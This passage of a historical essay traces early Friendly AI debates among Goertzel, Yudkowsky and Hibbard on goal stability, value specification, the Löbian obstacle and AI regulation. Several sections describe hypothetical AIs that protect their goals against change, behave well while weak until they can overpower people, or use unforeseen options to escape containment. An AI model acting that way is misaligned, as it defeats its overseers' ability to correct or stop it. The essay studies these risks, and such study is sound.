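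An AI would therefore have to develop these concepts through experience. But by then its mind would probably be so complicated that programmers would struggle to find the concepts. Each one would be spread over many parts of the system. Even if programmers found the concept of human happiness and linked it to the PleasureNode, Goertzel expected the AI's later self-modifications to undo the link.

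Goertzel therefore preferred to instil the Hard values by teaching. Teachers would directly increase the AI's pleasure when it was around living things and happy people. The AI would need sensors good enough to recognise both, which Novamente did not yet have. Goertzel warned that an AI lacking such sensors might become superhumanly intelligent without ever learning to tell whether a person is happy.

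Goertzel's experiments had already led him to correct his theory on one point. He thought that, in principle, an AI shouldn't need a basic value of keeping itself healthy, because it could work out that its health was useful to others. But his team's early prototypes did need one. They had to know immediately that using up all the available memory was bad, without deriving it from the good of the universe. This is the only experimental result in the essay, and it favours a rather concrete basic value, though Goertzel thought designers might be able to remove it from a more mature system.

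He said it was "anybody's guess" whether an AI would keep its original values once people could no longer understand or control it. He thought the Easy values had a better chance, and that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer of survival" if more abstract values supported them.

### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky (2002) replied on SL4 on 6 May, in *Ben's Thoughts on AI Morality*, that Goertzel had confused the structure of categories with the structure of events. Categories form a hierarchy because broad ones include narrow ones, as "animal" includes "dog", whereas goals form one because an agent pursues one thing in order to bring about another. The two hierarchies need not match. In chess, for instance, checkmate is a fairly specific kind of position, and players pursue much vaguer aims, such as controlling the centre, to reach it.

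Yudkowsky also thought most goals are neither very abstract nor very concrete. They tend to involve basic-level categories, which are roughly the most general ones people can still picture, such as "chair" rather than "furniture." He thought people could often understand Friendliness in such terms, and that an AI might learn to do so too. Even if the central ideas turned out to be highly abstract, he saw "no great difficulty" in keeping them stable, as long as the AI connected them to concrete ideas and kept getting feedback, which could be as simple as a programmer pressing a yes/no button.

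This is a good answer to the argument from the dual network, because how abstract a concept is doesn't show where it belongs among an agent's goals. It is less reassuring about stability, because a button helps only while the AI cares which answer the programmer gives, and Goertzel worried that it would stop caring.

### Joy, growth and choice

Two years later, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) proposed a value that he thought might last, which he called Voluntary Joyous Growth. He argued that an AI should try to maximise happiness, growth and choice. By growth he meant an increase in the amount and complexity of patterns in the universe. He included growth because an AI that cared only about happiness might turn everything into a single wave of pleasure with no minds left in it. An AI that didn't value choice might painlessly replace people with happier and more productive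 beings.

Goertzel supported the proposal with the idea of an attractor, a pattern that a system tends to fall into from many different starting points. He suggested that some principles are attractors across the whole universe. In his view, life spreads, becomes more complex, and produces creatures with stronger wills and a greater capacity for joy. He thought a self-modifying AI would be more likely to keep such a principle than a specific rule like "Don't kill humans", which he put in the same class as "Don't eat yellow snow". He also doubted that an AI would keep Yudkowsky's ideal of humaneness, which he considered too messy, and he wasn't sure he wanted it to. Most people would probably count belief in God among the good parts of human nature, for example, but Goertzel hoped that AIs would not inherit it. Appealing instead to what wiser humans would want would require someone to decide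 what counts as wiser.

The comparison with evolution is weak because evolution kept the patterns that survived and reproduced, and a single machine that edits its own code doesn't face the same selection. Goertzel himself attributed compassion to the advantage of keeping fellow members of a small tribe alive, and a superintelligence might gain no such advantage from keeping humans alive.

Goertzel's proposal also shows how stability can conflict with safety. A very general value may survive because many worlds satisfy it, but some of those worlds contain no people. Goertzel wrote that Joyous Growth without choice was definitely not Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. With choice included, the AI would consider people's wishes, but when wishes conflicted it would favour whichever being's choice led to more happiness and growth, so humans might regularly be overruled. Goertzel doubted that anyone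 could guarantee that people who wanted to keep living on Earth as they do now would be able to.

He hoped to teach the AI the principle and also build it into the whole architecture. Novamente consisted of many semi-autonomous programs, and he could reward each one for producing new patterns or ideas that led to pleasure. He argued that the value of choice was already part of the design, because the programs made their own choices. But the ants in a colony also make their own choices, and the colony doesn't respect the choices of other insects.

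Goertzel didn't want anyone to act on his intuitions yet. He proposed experimenting first with AIs below human level that could modify themselves to some extent. If the results were frightening, people could build a stable AI to prevent dangerous research and keep human life roughly as it was. Otherwise they could create self-improving AI. He expected the experiments to show whether abstract principles last longer, but conceded that the experiments would be "of limited value" because the later change would make earlier understanding obsolete.

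### Knowing the result but not the moves

The Institute's main reply to people who thought a superior mind would be unpredictable was that designers don't need to predict its every step. In a September 2000 message, *Re: Why would AI want to be friendly?*, Yudkowsky wrote that past a certain level of intelligence, "you can specify supergoals but not subgoals". Designers would tell the AI what to achieve and leave the methods to it. He returned to the idea in an October 2008 blog post, "Expected Creative Surprises", where he found "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes" (quoted in Yampolskiy 2019, *Unpredictability of AI*).

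Chess is the standard example. Under the Elo rating system, if one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. A lead of 400 points gives 1/1.1, or about 0.91. The weaker player can expect to lose badly over ten games, but she can't name the moves that will beat her. If she could always find them, she would be just as strong. With a lead of 800 points, the expected score rises to about 0.99, even though the moves have become harder for her to foresee.

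A player would find it hard to predict the moves of an opponent who chose them by rolling dice, but she could be sure of beating him. So she can infer very little about the result of a game from being unable to predict her opponent's moves. To predict the result, she has to know how strong he is and what he is trying to do.

In chess she knows what he is trying to do, because the rules define winning. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the stronger player has taken a bribe to lose, and he can always lose when he wants to. With a lead of 400 rating points, his expected score is 0.9 × 0.91, or about 0.82. With 800 points it is about 0.89. However strong he becomes, it never rises above 0.9, the probability that he is trying to win. In the same way, greater intelligence makes an AI more likely to achieve its goal, but this helps the designers only to the extent that they are right about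 what the goal is.

Designers may not learn much about an AI's supergoal by watching it work, because most of what a competent AI does would look the same whether that supergoal was Friendliness or hostility. Yudkowsky noticed a similar problem in 2000 with what the AI itself would learn. *Re: Frontiers of Friendly AI* quotes him as saying that the best way to play chess doesn't obviously depend on which of the two supergoals a machine has. He worried that the AI would therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals and almost nothing about Friendliness, which would stay "crystalline and brittle".

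Designers have one advantage over a chess opponent because they can look inside the machine. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, argued that people may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent "by inspecting its design". But inspection helps only if the designers can find the agent's goal in the design and understand what it would lead to.

Unlike the world, chess also has a short list of legal moves. Contributors to Arbital, an online reference work about AI alignment, worried about agents that could win using options that people hadn't imagined and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them. They pointed out that people in the tenth century couldn't have contained people from the twentieth, although the two groups were biologically the same. Such surprises may be welcome if an AI has a good goal, but they make an AI with a bad goal very hard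 to stop.

Only the result matters in chess, so a player who wins doesn't regret sacrificing her queen, but people would care a great deal about what an AI sacrificed along the way. Yampolskiy notes that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Designers who want to predict a good outcome therefore have to include in the goal everything they would mind losing.

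### A thousand changes in a row

Even if the designers get the goal right at first, the AI may not keep it. In *Novamente goal system*, sent to SL4 on 8 March, Goertzel (2002) described how an AI could lose its Friendliness while trying to preserve it. A small mistake in modifying itself could make it slightly worse at judging what is Friendly, and it would then use that worse judgement to decide what to change next. Goertzel thought an AI would almost inevitably make such a mistake at some point.

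If each modification independently has a 0.999 probability of preserving the goal, the probability that the goal survives 1,000 modifications is 0.999^1000, or about 0.37. After 10,000 modifications, it is about 1 in 22,000. For the goal to have a 99 percent chance of surviving a billion modifications, the number Yudkowsky mentioned in *What I Think, If Not Why*, each modification could have only about a 1 in 100 billion chance of failure. A billion modifications over two years is about sixteen a second, so people couldn't check them one by one.

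There is good reason to doubt the assumption behind these figures that the AI's mistakes are independent. An AI with a goal has a reason to check each change and reject any that would alter that goal, like the AI in Yudkowsky's 2001 example that resisted losing its third supergoal. The researcher Steve Omohundro made a general argument of this kind in 2008. According to Goertzel and Pitt's *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness* (2012), he expected almost any advanced AI to try to protect its utility function, the formula by which it ranks outcomes.

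Yudkowsky had said much the same to Goertzel in May 2002. Goertzel had compared goal systems to the weather. Heuristic arguments about the weather's stability were popular until people learned of Edward Lorenz's work on chaos. Goertzel suspected that the serious study of goal systems would have to wait for AIs about as intelligent as chimpanzees. In *Re: supergoal stability*, Yudkowsky objected that a Friendly AI, unlike the weather, makes choices. He added that anyone who saw a self-improving mind as "randomly drifting" would miss the forces that make it more than that.

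A simple model shows where they disagreed. Suppose each modification adds one unit of error to the AI's idea of Friendliness, always in the same direction, and that before each addition the AI multiplies its existing error by some factor.

| Factor | What happens to earlier errors | Total error after 1,000 modifications |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | The AI corrects half of them each time | 2 units |
| 1 | They stay as they are | 1,000 units |
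| 1.01 | They make the AI's judgement slightly worse | About 2.1 million units |

Yudkowsky expected a factor below 1, because the AI would be trying to correct itself, while Goertzel feared one above 1. A system can therefore make choices, which affect the factor, and still be the kind of dynamical system Goertzel had in mind. Goertzel (2008) later suggested using the theory of iterated random functions to study goal drift as the repeated application of mappings, though he said he hadn't come close to proving his ideas correct.

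Checking each change against the present goal can keep new errors out, but it doesn't bring the factor below 1, because an old error is already part of the standard the AI checks against. To correct an old error, the AI needs something else to compare itself with, such as a record of its original goal or people who can tell it that it is wrong. Yudkowsky's 2001 design tried to meet this need by making the AI treat its description of Friendliness as a theory about something outside itself.

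Goertzel considered giving the AI an extra goal of never letting its concept of Friendliness change much. He thought this would be extremely difficult, because each concept in a mind gets its meaning from its connections to the others. Even if the AI left "Friendliness" untouched, it could change the concept's meaning by modifying the concepts connected to it. He suggested that the AI might keep a human idea of Friendliness only by continuing to deal with Friendly people, though he didn't claim this would be enough. He compared this to the way members of a culture keep their concepts similar by talking to one another.

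The reply that an AI will check its changes therefore depends on several conditions. The AI must have a definite goal and understand itself well enough to see how a change would affect that goal. It needs both before it starts making important changes, or its values may drift before they become fixed, as Yudkowsky feared in 2008. Its method of checking must also work.

Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that the method has a blind spot that would sooner or later let a fatal change through, and that otherwise it catches everything. The goal then has at least a 0.95 probability of surviving any number of modifications. That is far better than the 0.37 for a thousand modifications, but almost all the risk now comes from the original design. *An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* describes a similar weakness in processes of self-revision that stop when no further change seems needed.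 For example, a person revising her morality may stop once she no longer wants to change it, but if she began with a mistake, she may be satisfied with the wrong morality.

Goertzel's blog post *Chinese Parent Theorem* (2010) distinguishes keeping a goal from choosing a good one. It discusses "provably steadfast" AI, which would keep its initial goals as it became incomprehensible to its creators. Both men recognised that steadfastness was only part of Yudkowsky's problem. A steadfast AI with a bad goal would be worse than one that drifted, because drift might improve the goal.

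### Trusting a smarter successor

An AI that improves itself is in much the same position as its designers, because it has to decide whether to create a mind more intelligent than its own. A lesser intelligence can't accurately predict all the decisions of a greater one, a rule that came to be known as Vinge's Principle. The AI must therefore approve its successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares, two researchers at MIRI, called this kind of reasoning Vingean reflection.

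One natural approach is mathematical proof. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe, and suppose it is considering building a faster successor that will follow the same rule with the same axioms. The AI doesn't know what its successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have a proof of safety for each action. To conclude that those actions will be safe, the AI needs to prove that whatever T proves is true.

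Löb's theorem, from 1955, rules this out. If a set of axioms T is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic and proves "if T proves P, then P is true", then T also proves P. If an AI reasoning from T could prove the quoted statement for every P, it could prove every P, including that 0 equals 1. So as long as its axioms are consistent, the AI can't prove in general that they are trustworthy, and it can't approve its successor in this way.

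An AI can approve a successor that uses weaker axioms than its own. For example, T1 could consist of a basic set of axioms, T0, plus the assumption that whatever T0 proves is true. T2 would add the same assumption about T1, and so on. An AI that uses T1000 can trust a successor that uses T999, which can trust one that uses T998. After a thousand generations the AI reaches T0 and can't approve another successor by this method. Each new version may be faster and more capable than the last, but it has to reason from weaker axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this difficulty the Löbian obstacle. Researchers have found partial ways around it.

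The theorem is certain, but its implications for AI are narrow. It shows that an agent that insists on a formal proof that its successor can be trusted can't get one in the most obvious way if the successor uses equally strong axioms. It doesn't show that a real AI would lose its goals. An AI could still have good but inconclusive reasons to trust its successor, just as people routinely rely on their own future reasoning without such a proof.

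The obstacle mattered to the Institute because Yudkowsky wanted more than a high probability of success. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasted "probabilistic" self-modification with deductive self-improvement that preserves an invariant, a property unchanged by each modification. In it, he also warned that the invariant might not do what the programmer thought. Even a complete solution to the Löbian obstacle would not remove that danger, because an AI can pass on the wrong goal without error.

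### Proofs and better odds

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, offers a short proof that superintelligence is unpredictable. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself and would be just as intelligent. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so no person can predict its decisions.

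This makes it very plausible that nobody can predict everything a superintelligence will do. But people may still be able to predict many of its actions, and Yampolskiy says they may do better than chance. The proof also doesn't account for time. A much slower mind might still reach the same decision if it had long enough, as Sullivan's argument about universal computers implied.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will "forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility". This doesn't follow from his proof. A programmer can sometimes prove that a chess program will play only legal moves even though she can't predict how any game will go. He also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a particular way. But designers don't have to judge every possible program, and can choose to write one whose behaviour they can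 prove something about.

The harder question is whether designers can state and prove the property they want. Unlike "legal move", "Friendly" has no exact definition, and moral philosophers had long struggled to formalise human morality. Goertzel and Pitt gave this as one of three reasons for doubting that anyone would prove an AI to be Friendly. The other two were that the proof would probably require major advances in several branches of mathematics and that, if it depended on the AI's surroundings, somebody would have to formalise those too. The physical world is enormously complicated, and physicists lack a complete and consistent theory of it.

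These reasons suggest that such a proof would be very difficult, but they don't show that it is impossible. They also apply much more to proving that an AI will have good effects than to proving that it will keep a particular goal. Proving that it will keep a goal may require no theory of morality and only a limited model of the world, though the proof must still assume that the hardware works as specified. Goertzel and Pitt wrote that they "would love to be proven wrong".

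They recommended trying to make AI "significantly more likely than not to be Friendly" and suggested nine ways to do so, including giving the AI rich ethical instruction suited to its stage of development, building a community of AIs that support one another, and keeping early self-improvement slow, with people closely involved. They also recommended stable, hierarchical goal systems, although ten years earlier Goertzel had thought Yudkowsky's hierarchy would cause an upheaval.

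Someone who raised the probability of a good outcome from 50 to 80 percent would have done enormous good, but the remaining 20 percent chance of disaster could still be a strong reason to wait. Goertzel and Pitt instead advised developing advanced AI sooner rather than later, together with theories of AI ethics, before so much technology was available that less scrupulous people could rush ahead.

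Goertzel never entirely gave up on mathematics. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he is still looking for a "formally sound and practical" way to let an AI improve itself in unforeseen ways while preserving what matters most. He also considers an AI whose goals may change, but only moderately.

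## Did the uncertainty call for public control rather than private design?

Goertzel and Yudkowsky argued about which values designers should give an AI and whether the AI would keep them. Bill Hibbard, the Wisconsin computer scientist, thought the designers wouldn't get to choose those values. On 9 May 2003 he sent SL4 and another AI list a four-point attack on the Institute's guidelines, and it started several weeks of argument.

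### Hibbard's critique

In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003), Hibbard complained above all that the Institute (SIAI) ignored politics. Yudkowsky had written in 2001 that he expected any regulations from Congress to be "completely unworkable". He counted instead on the most advanced projects to have the brightest researchers, who would be the most likely to handle the problem well. Hibbard answered that history shows that it is dangerous to trust individuals' good intentions.

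Hibbard agreed that individual researchers would have the breakthrough ideas, and that many of them would want AI to serve everyone. But he didn't think they could keep control of those ideas. They would publish them, sell them or develop them for an employer, or a government would seize them, as had happened with research on cryptography in the 1970s. The most powerful AIs would run on computers that cost five billion dollars, and the owners of those computers would decide what the AIs valued. Corporations would choose profit, and governments political and military power. Hibbard thought only a strong public movement, working through elected government, could force them to protect everyone's interests. He wanted an agency to monitor AI development and enforce the rules, much as regulators already dealt with dangerous cars and pollution.

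Hibbard also objected that the guidelines relied on words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them. Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness required the AI to know most humans well enough to separate what they share from their individual personalities. Only a superintelligence could do that, so the programmers would decide what to teach the AI until it became one. Yudkowsky had left these questions open because he expected programmers to make mistakes. Hibbard saw a loophole that rich organisations could use to build AIs that served the organisations' own interests.

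### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered the next day, in the first of many messages headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. He thought that few people want to destroy the world and that the danger was that someone would do it by accident. Someone who believed that AIs do as they are told would think the big question was who gives the orders. In his view, such a person wouldn't take over the world, but with enough computing power might destroy the world by building an AI he didn't understand.

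Yudkowsky concluded that there was "nothing to fight over". He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values would also know how to give it values that fairly represented humanity. People who fought over the choice were fighting over "who gets to commit suicide", because anyone without that knowledge would fail whatever values they wanted the AI to have.

This argument is strong against selfish builders who are also incompetent, but much weaker against competent ones, because being able to build a fair AI doesn't make someone want to. Yudkowsky said he found it hard to believe that anyone who truly mastered the art would use it for something "so small and mean". He was again trusting the character of talented individuals, which was what Hibbard had complained about.

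He then listed six assumptions that he thought lay behind Hibbard's politics, and rejected all of them. Hibbard replied to each on 11 May.

| What Yudkowsky thought Hibbard assumed | Hibbard's answer |
|---|---|
| AIs are tools that amplify their users' short-term goals | He never said "short-term", since intelligence involves understanding long-term effects |
| An AI's power depends on its hardware, and everyone has much the same theory | Algorithms matter too, but powerful organisations will get hold of the essential ones |
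| There will be no hard takeoff and no "first" AI | He didn't see where this came from, and his book discussed how AIs would evolve |
| It is easy to give an AI any morality one likes | He never said that building safe AI was easy |
| Officials can look at a design and tell whether it is safe | Officials already regulate nuclear power, and without regulation AI will be unsafe |
| Officials can understand some feature of AIs over which builders and society have conflicting interests | An AI built for profit may enrich its owners at everyone else's expense, and one built for military victory may kill many people |

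Yudkowsky largely agreed about the undefined words. He called *Creating Friendly AI* "confessedly incomplete" and was alarmed that he didn't yet have the whole specification. A finished theory would have to describe everything in terms of physical things, the AI's sensory information, and computations it could perform. But he denied that better definitions would let anyone enforce Friendliness. He said he couldn't write guidelines that would make a project safe unless its researchers understood the subject well enough to have written the guidelines themselves.

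### Values or reasoning

In his message of 11 May, Hibbard also explained a more basic disagreement. He thought of an AI as a system that learns by reinforcement. It has built-in values and tries to satisfy them, using a model of the world to work out which actions will do so in the long run. In his view, people could control only those values and the accuracy of the AI's learning and reasoning. The Institute was trying to make AI safe by managing how an AI reflected on its goals, which Hibbard considered the wrong thing to focus on.

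He wanted the initial values to be simple measures of human happiness. He wrote that a baby starts out loving its mother for warmth, milk and smiles, and connects these to a much richer understanding of her as its mind grows. An AI would likewise start from signs of happiness and learn what makes people happy over a lifetime. He thought its first teachers should be well-adjusted people, screened like those who control major weapons.

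Durant Schoon, another list member, defended the Institute on 14 May. He argued that an AI could reconstruct damaged values if it understood why they were right, but not if it had merely held them. He also asked why Hibbard expected simple values to develop in the right way. Hibbard answered that "values can only be derived from other values", so an AI would need some values by which to judge its own, and that the Institute had failed to define these.

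Hibbard was right that Yudkowsky's design needed a starting point, but the argument applies to Hibbard's own design too. An AI must start with something, but a machine that starts with smiles and pleasant voices may not come to value what a child does, because the child also has a human brain.

### One enforceable regulation

On 26 May Yudkowsky challenged Hibbard to describe one regulation, in enough detail to enforce, that would improve the chances of a safe Singularity if the government tried to do so. He said no supporter of regulation had yet met this challenge.

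Hibbard replied three days later that his argument rested on the high probability of unsafe AI without regulation. He didn't claim to know how to regulate AI and had no practical experience of politics or law enforcement, but he offered a draft regulation. It would require any learning machine capable of at least N operations per second to have human happiness as its only initial reinforcement value. A separate program, trained by experts on human behaviour, would recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language. Hibbard guessed that N might be 10^15, 25 times the speed of the Japanese supercomputer he cited as an example.

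In the strict version of his plan, only a government project could build such machines, with exemptions for uses that posed no danger. Inspectors would look for illegal projects by watching chips and expert designers. Every chip above N/1,000 or N/10,000 operations per second would contain a device that shut it down if someone used it in a large cluster without a certificate. Police would recruit informers among AI designers, and treaties would extend the system abroad. In a looser version, private projects could get licences if they accepted inspectors on their design teams.

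Hibbard listed ways this plan could fail. For example, somebody might build a human-level AI that needed only 10^11 operations per second, a ten-thousandth of his limit. A single chip below the monitoring threshold could then run it. He wrote that no plan could meet every contingency and that people would have to adapt.

Hibbard's draft met part of the challenge. It had a measurable threshold, a list of things to inspect and someone to inspect them. It is harder to say whether it would have improved the odds of safe AI. On that point Hibbard relied on his estimate, given on 26 May, that the probability of unsafe AI without regulation was close to 1.0.

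The case for regulation depends heavily on that figure. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a clumsy regulation has a 30 percent chance of working, and that the probability of a good outcome is 0.3 if it works and zero if it doesn't. The overall probability of a good outcome is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. If the probability without regulation is 0.01, the regulation is well worth trying. If it is 0.2, the regulation does more harm than good. Hibbard supported his figure by arguing that rich institutions have motives to build unsafe AI and that even well-meaning ones may compromise safety for mildly selfish reasons. These are reasons to think the risk is high, but they don't make disaster nearly certain. Yudkowsky also thought most projects would be dangerous. He hoped that one very careful project would succeed, and the strict version of Hibbard's plan would have outlawed any such private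 project.

Yudkowsky attacked the draft on the day it appeared. He wrote, in a passage that Hibbard quoted in his answer, that quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy the required value as well as happy people would. He predicted that the AI would seem to work until it had the power to replace humans with mannequins, or until it calculated that it could win the fight. He said that if he were given to passing regulations, he would prohibit Hibbard's reinforcement architecture. That would have been a specific regulation, but he didn't say how anyone would enforce it.

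If Yudkowsky was right about the mannequins, the law would have made things worse by forcing every project to use the same fatal design, including projects that might have found a better one. But the inspections don't depend on that design. A government could have kept the computing threshold and the licences and required something other than happiness.

Hibbard answered that an intelligent mind would have a model of the world in which happiness goes with family, food, freedom and meaningful work. He wrote that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice, but it never occurred to him to replace her with a doll and a tape recording. The example doesn't quite help him, because he cared about his wife as well as the sound, whereas the AI in his draft valued signs of happiness.

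### Legislators and the Institute

By then the debate was also about whom to trust. Samantha Atkins, another SL4 member, had written on 21 May that most Americans believed in demons and couldn't find Iraq on a map, and that Hibbard's faith in them was touching. On 29 May Yudkowsky wrote that there was "no divine right of democracy" and that Congress was dangerous because it couldn't understand how little it knew. Hibbard thanked him for his honesty and said that everyone would have to decide whether to trust their elected representatives or the Institute. In a note added to his critique, he compared the Institute's people to the Marxists he had debated in the 1960s and 1970s, who also claimed to act in humanity's interest while despising ordinary humans.

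Hibbard and Yudkowsky had each found a real weakness in the other's position. Legislators may well write a bad design into law, and a small, unaccountable group may make a mistake that nobody else can stop. Yudkowsky's point that people may not know how little they know applies to private designers too. Hibbard at least provided for outside inspectors, and he argued that governments could hire people as able as any private designer, as they had for the Manhattan Project.

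### Was it a quarrel about speed?

On 23 May, before the challenge, Goertzel had suggested that the argument was really about what kind of takeoff to expect. In a passage that Hibbard quoted on the 26th, Goertzel divided the participants into those who thought a hard takeoff reasonably likely and those who expected a soft one. A soft takeoff allows for government regulation and careful peer review. Goertzel thought Hibbard was exploring those possibilities, while much of what the Institute said was more relevant to a hard takeoff. Goertzel himself expected a "semi-hard takeoff", which he didn't find very reassuring.

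Yudkowsky said on 10 May that he was concerned with AIs that "go FOOM", meaning a hard takeoff, and that he might write off other powerful programs as ordinary politics. Hibbard expected the first intelligent machines to be decades away, because he saw nobody making progress on connecting words such as "horse" to the sight, sound and smell of horses. He thought the Singularity would come years or decades after those machines, since a superintelligence would need a lot of experience to become wise. He also accepted that regulation would be too late if everything happened too quickly for the public to react.

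If Yudkowsky and Hibbard had agreed on a soft takeoff, Yudkowsky would have lost one of his best reasons for dismissing regulators, because officials could have learned from early failures and changed the rules. But he would still have thought Hibbard's design fatal. By his account the AI behaves well while it is weak, so inspectors might see only encouraging results during a slow takeoff, even over twenty years.

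If Hibbard and Yudkowsky had both expected a hard takeoff, Hibbard would have had to change his timetable. He thought regulation would be counterproductive until machines showed real intelligence, and he didn't expect people to demand it before then. In a hard takeoff, rules introduced at that point would come too late. His worry about AI's owners would also have become more urgent, because whoever controlled the first superintelligence would gain an enormous advantage almost at once. Yudkowsky's objections to that worry didn't depend on how fast AI improves. He denied that anyone could control a superintelligence without understanding it deeply, and he doubted that anyone who understood it that well would use it selfishly.

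Goertzel had explained why they disagreed about whether regulators would have time to act. But agreeing on speed would not have settled whether happiness was a safe value, whether selfish builders could also be competent, or what "good" meant in the guidelines.

### Hibbard on the volition proposal

The Institute's 2004 volition proposal resolved some of these complaints. In *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory*, Hibbard (2005) called the proposal an improvement because it no longer relied on undefined words such as "valid" and "good". Apart from some confusion about what belonged in a theory of intelligence, he thought it resembled his own plan to combine everyone's long-term happiness into a single value. But he objected to working out a "final" answer in advance, because he saw no sign that history would ever reach a final state. He preferred a continuing exchange between people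 and the AI.

Hibbard read the proposal as still telling people to stay out of politics, because designers with evil intentions and designers with good ones were equally likely to produce unfriendly AI. He concluded that the Institute must be planning to build AI before anyone else, but he found it hard to imagine it beating competitors that included Google, IBM, Microsoft and the American defence department. Even if it succeeded, he expected the government to take over. He cited George Davida, a professor in Milwaukee who applied for a patent on an encryption device in 1977. According to Hibbard, the government threatened Davida with prison if he continued or publicised his work.

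Hibbard also asked what would happen if people's extrapolated wishes never converged. The Institute's system might then decide not to create a superintelligence, but this would not stop another group from building one by a different method. The question is difficult for any plan that depends on a single careful project, because that project's caution gives others time to catch up.

Hibbard was less convincing about mathematics. The Institute hoped to prove that an AI's main goal would never change. In response, Hibbard cited Gödel's theorem, which says that certain consistent formal systems leave some truths unproved. He also cited the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that machines based on such systems must be less capable than humans. But a system can leave some truths unproved and still prove the one its designers need. Penrose's argument also requires humans to see truths that no such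 machine can, which is very hard to establish.

Three days before the first Singularity Summit in May 2006, Hibbard asked in *a question for Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2006) whether the Institute intended to take over the world before governments had time to react. If it didn't, he asked how anyone would enforce its design without government action.

### The smiling faces

A few weeks later Yudkowsky asked SL4 for comments on two draft chapters for a book that Bostrom was editing. One used a 2001 proposal by Hibbard as an example of failure. Hibbard had suggested building simple machines that learned to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as their basic emotion, so that they would love all humans. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures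 of smiling faces.

Yudkowsky introduced the danger with a well-known story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network on photographs with and without camouflaged tanks, but it learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. The story may not be true. In the published version of a later chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2012) admits that he couldn't find a first-hand report. He maintained that such failures were a serious problem in practice.

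Hibbard protested on 5 June 2006 that he had never proposed using the Army's kind of network. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could build one that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that it would "certainly not be fooled" by tiny pictures. He had also replaced the proposal in 2004 with one in which the AI kept learning what counts as human happiness, and people's agreement reinforced what it learned. A separate process learned how to act, with recognised happiness as its reward.

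Yudkowsky replied the next day that the picture looked foolish only to someone who already knew what the programmers wanted. The AI doesn't inspect its code and reject it for doing the wrong thing, because "the AI *is* the code". A young AI can't make molecular smiles, so nobody teaches it that they don't count. Once it can make them, they far outnumber the programmers' frowns.

On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether reinforcement learning must lead to a failure of intelligence or a failure of friendliness. Hibbard repudiated the hard-wired recogniser, though he wasn't sure it would inevitably have failed, and asked Yudkowsky to attack a stronger design. The AI in that design would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so that it had no reason to kill unhappy people. It would average happiness, so that it gained nothing by changing the number of people, and it would give extra weight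 to unhappiness.

In his clearest explanation, on 12 June, Yudkowsky said he meant a failure of friendliness. He argued that a superintelligence can easily *discriminate* between a human smile and a drawing of one, but the pictures don't determine whether it *classifies* both as happiness. In his example, the programmers show a young AI three human smiles, marked as good, and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. The rules "human smile" and "anything shaped like a smile" both classify all fifteen correctly. Later the AI meets eighteen new things, including two human smiles and three molecular ones. The two rules give different results for the molecular smiles, and the AI can't work out which rule the programmers meant just by being more intelligent.

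Hibbard answered that humans overwhelmingly agree about what a human is, so an AI rewarded for agreeing with people's classifications would learn that a molecular smile isn't a human. This is better than his first reply because it gives the AI an incentive to learn what people mean. But Yudkowsky had already asked what would count as agreement. If the AI's standard is a recognisable "Yes! Good job!", tiny speakers could produce that too. Hibbard had moved the problem from recognising happiness to recognising agreement, though continued correction might expose mistakes that would go unnoticed with a fixed recogniser.

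In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining an AI smart enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognise a face. There is no contradiction if the AI recognises the face but was never given a reason to prefer it. Hibbard's complaint about fairness was more reasonable, since Yudkowsky kept the 2001 passage as his example although Hibbard had already revised it. Yudkowsky thought the revision had the same flaw, and he recorded both the revision and Hibbard's objection in a footnote. He later retold the dispute in *Magical Categories*.

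Hibbard had written in 2003 that nobody could predict a superintelligent AI's detailed thoughts, but that it would try to satisfy its values. Yudkowsky's argument starts from the same prediction. Hibbard's precautions were meant to stop an AI that understood happiness but served it perversely, for example by killing the unhappy. Yudkowsky expected an earlier mistake, in which training left the AI with a value nobody had intended, and he thought tests on a weak AI would fail to reveal it. His argument didn't depend on the result being smiling faces. Hibbard didn't think anyone could prove that an AI would remain friendly forever, so he settled for making it more likely.

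The exchange also shows how much Yudkowsky's views had changed since 2003. When Hibbard remarked that Yudkowsky surely hadn't repudiated everything in *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't think offhand of any positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard piece of probability theory. A law requiring his 2001 design would have had the same fault he found in Hibbard's draft.

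### The dialogue of 2012

Six years later the Institute had an executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, who took Hibbard's political worries more seriously. Their letters from April to July 2012 appeared as *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012). They began with six statements they both accepted: involuntary death is bad and technology could prevent it; people can enhance themselves by merging with technology; humanity is on a risky course; artificial general intelligence (AGI) is likely this century; it could be either disastrous or the best thing that ever happens to us; and a good result will take careful effort.

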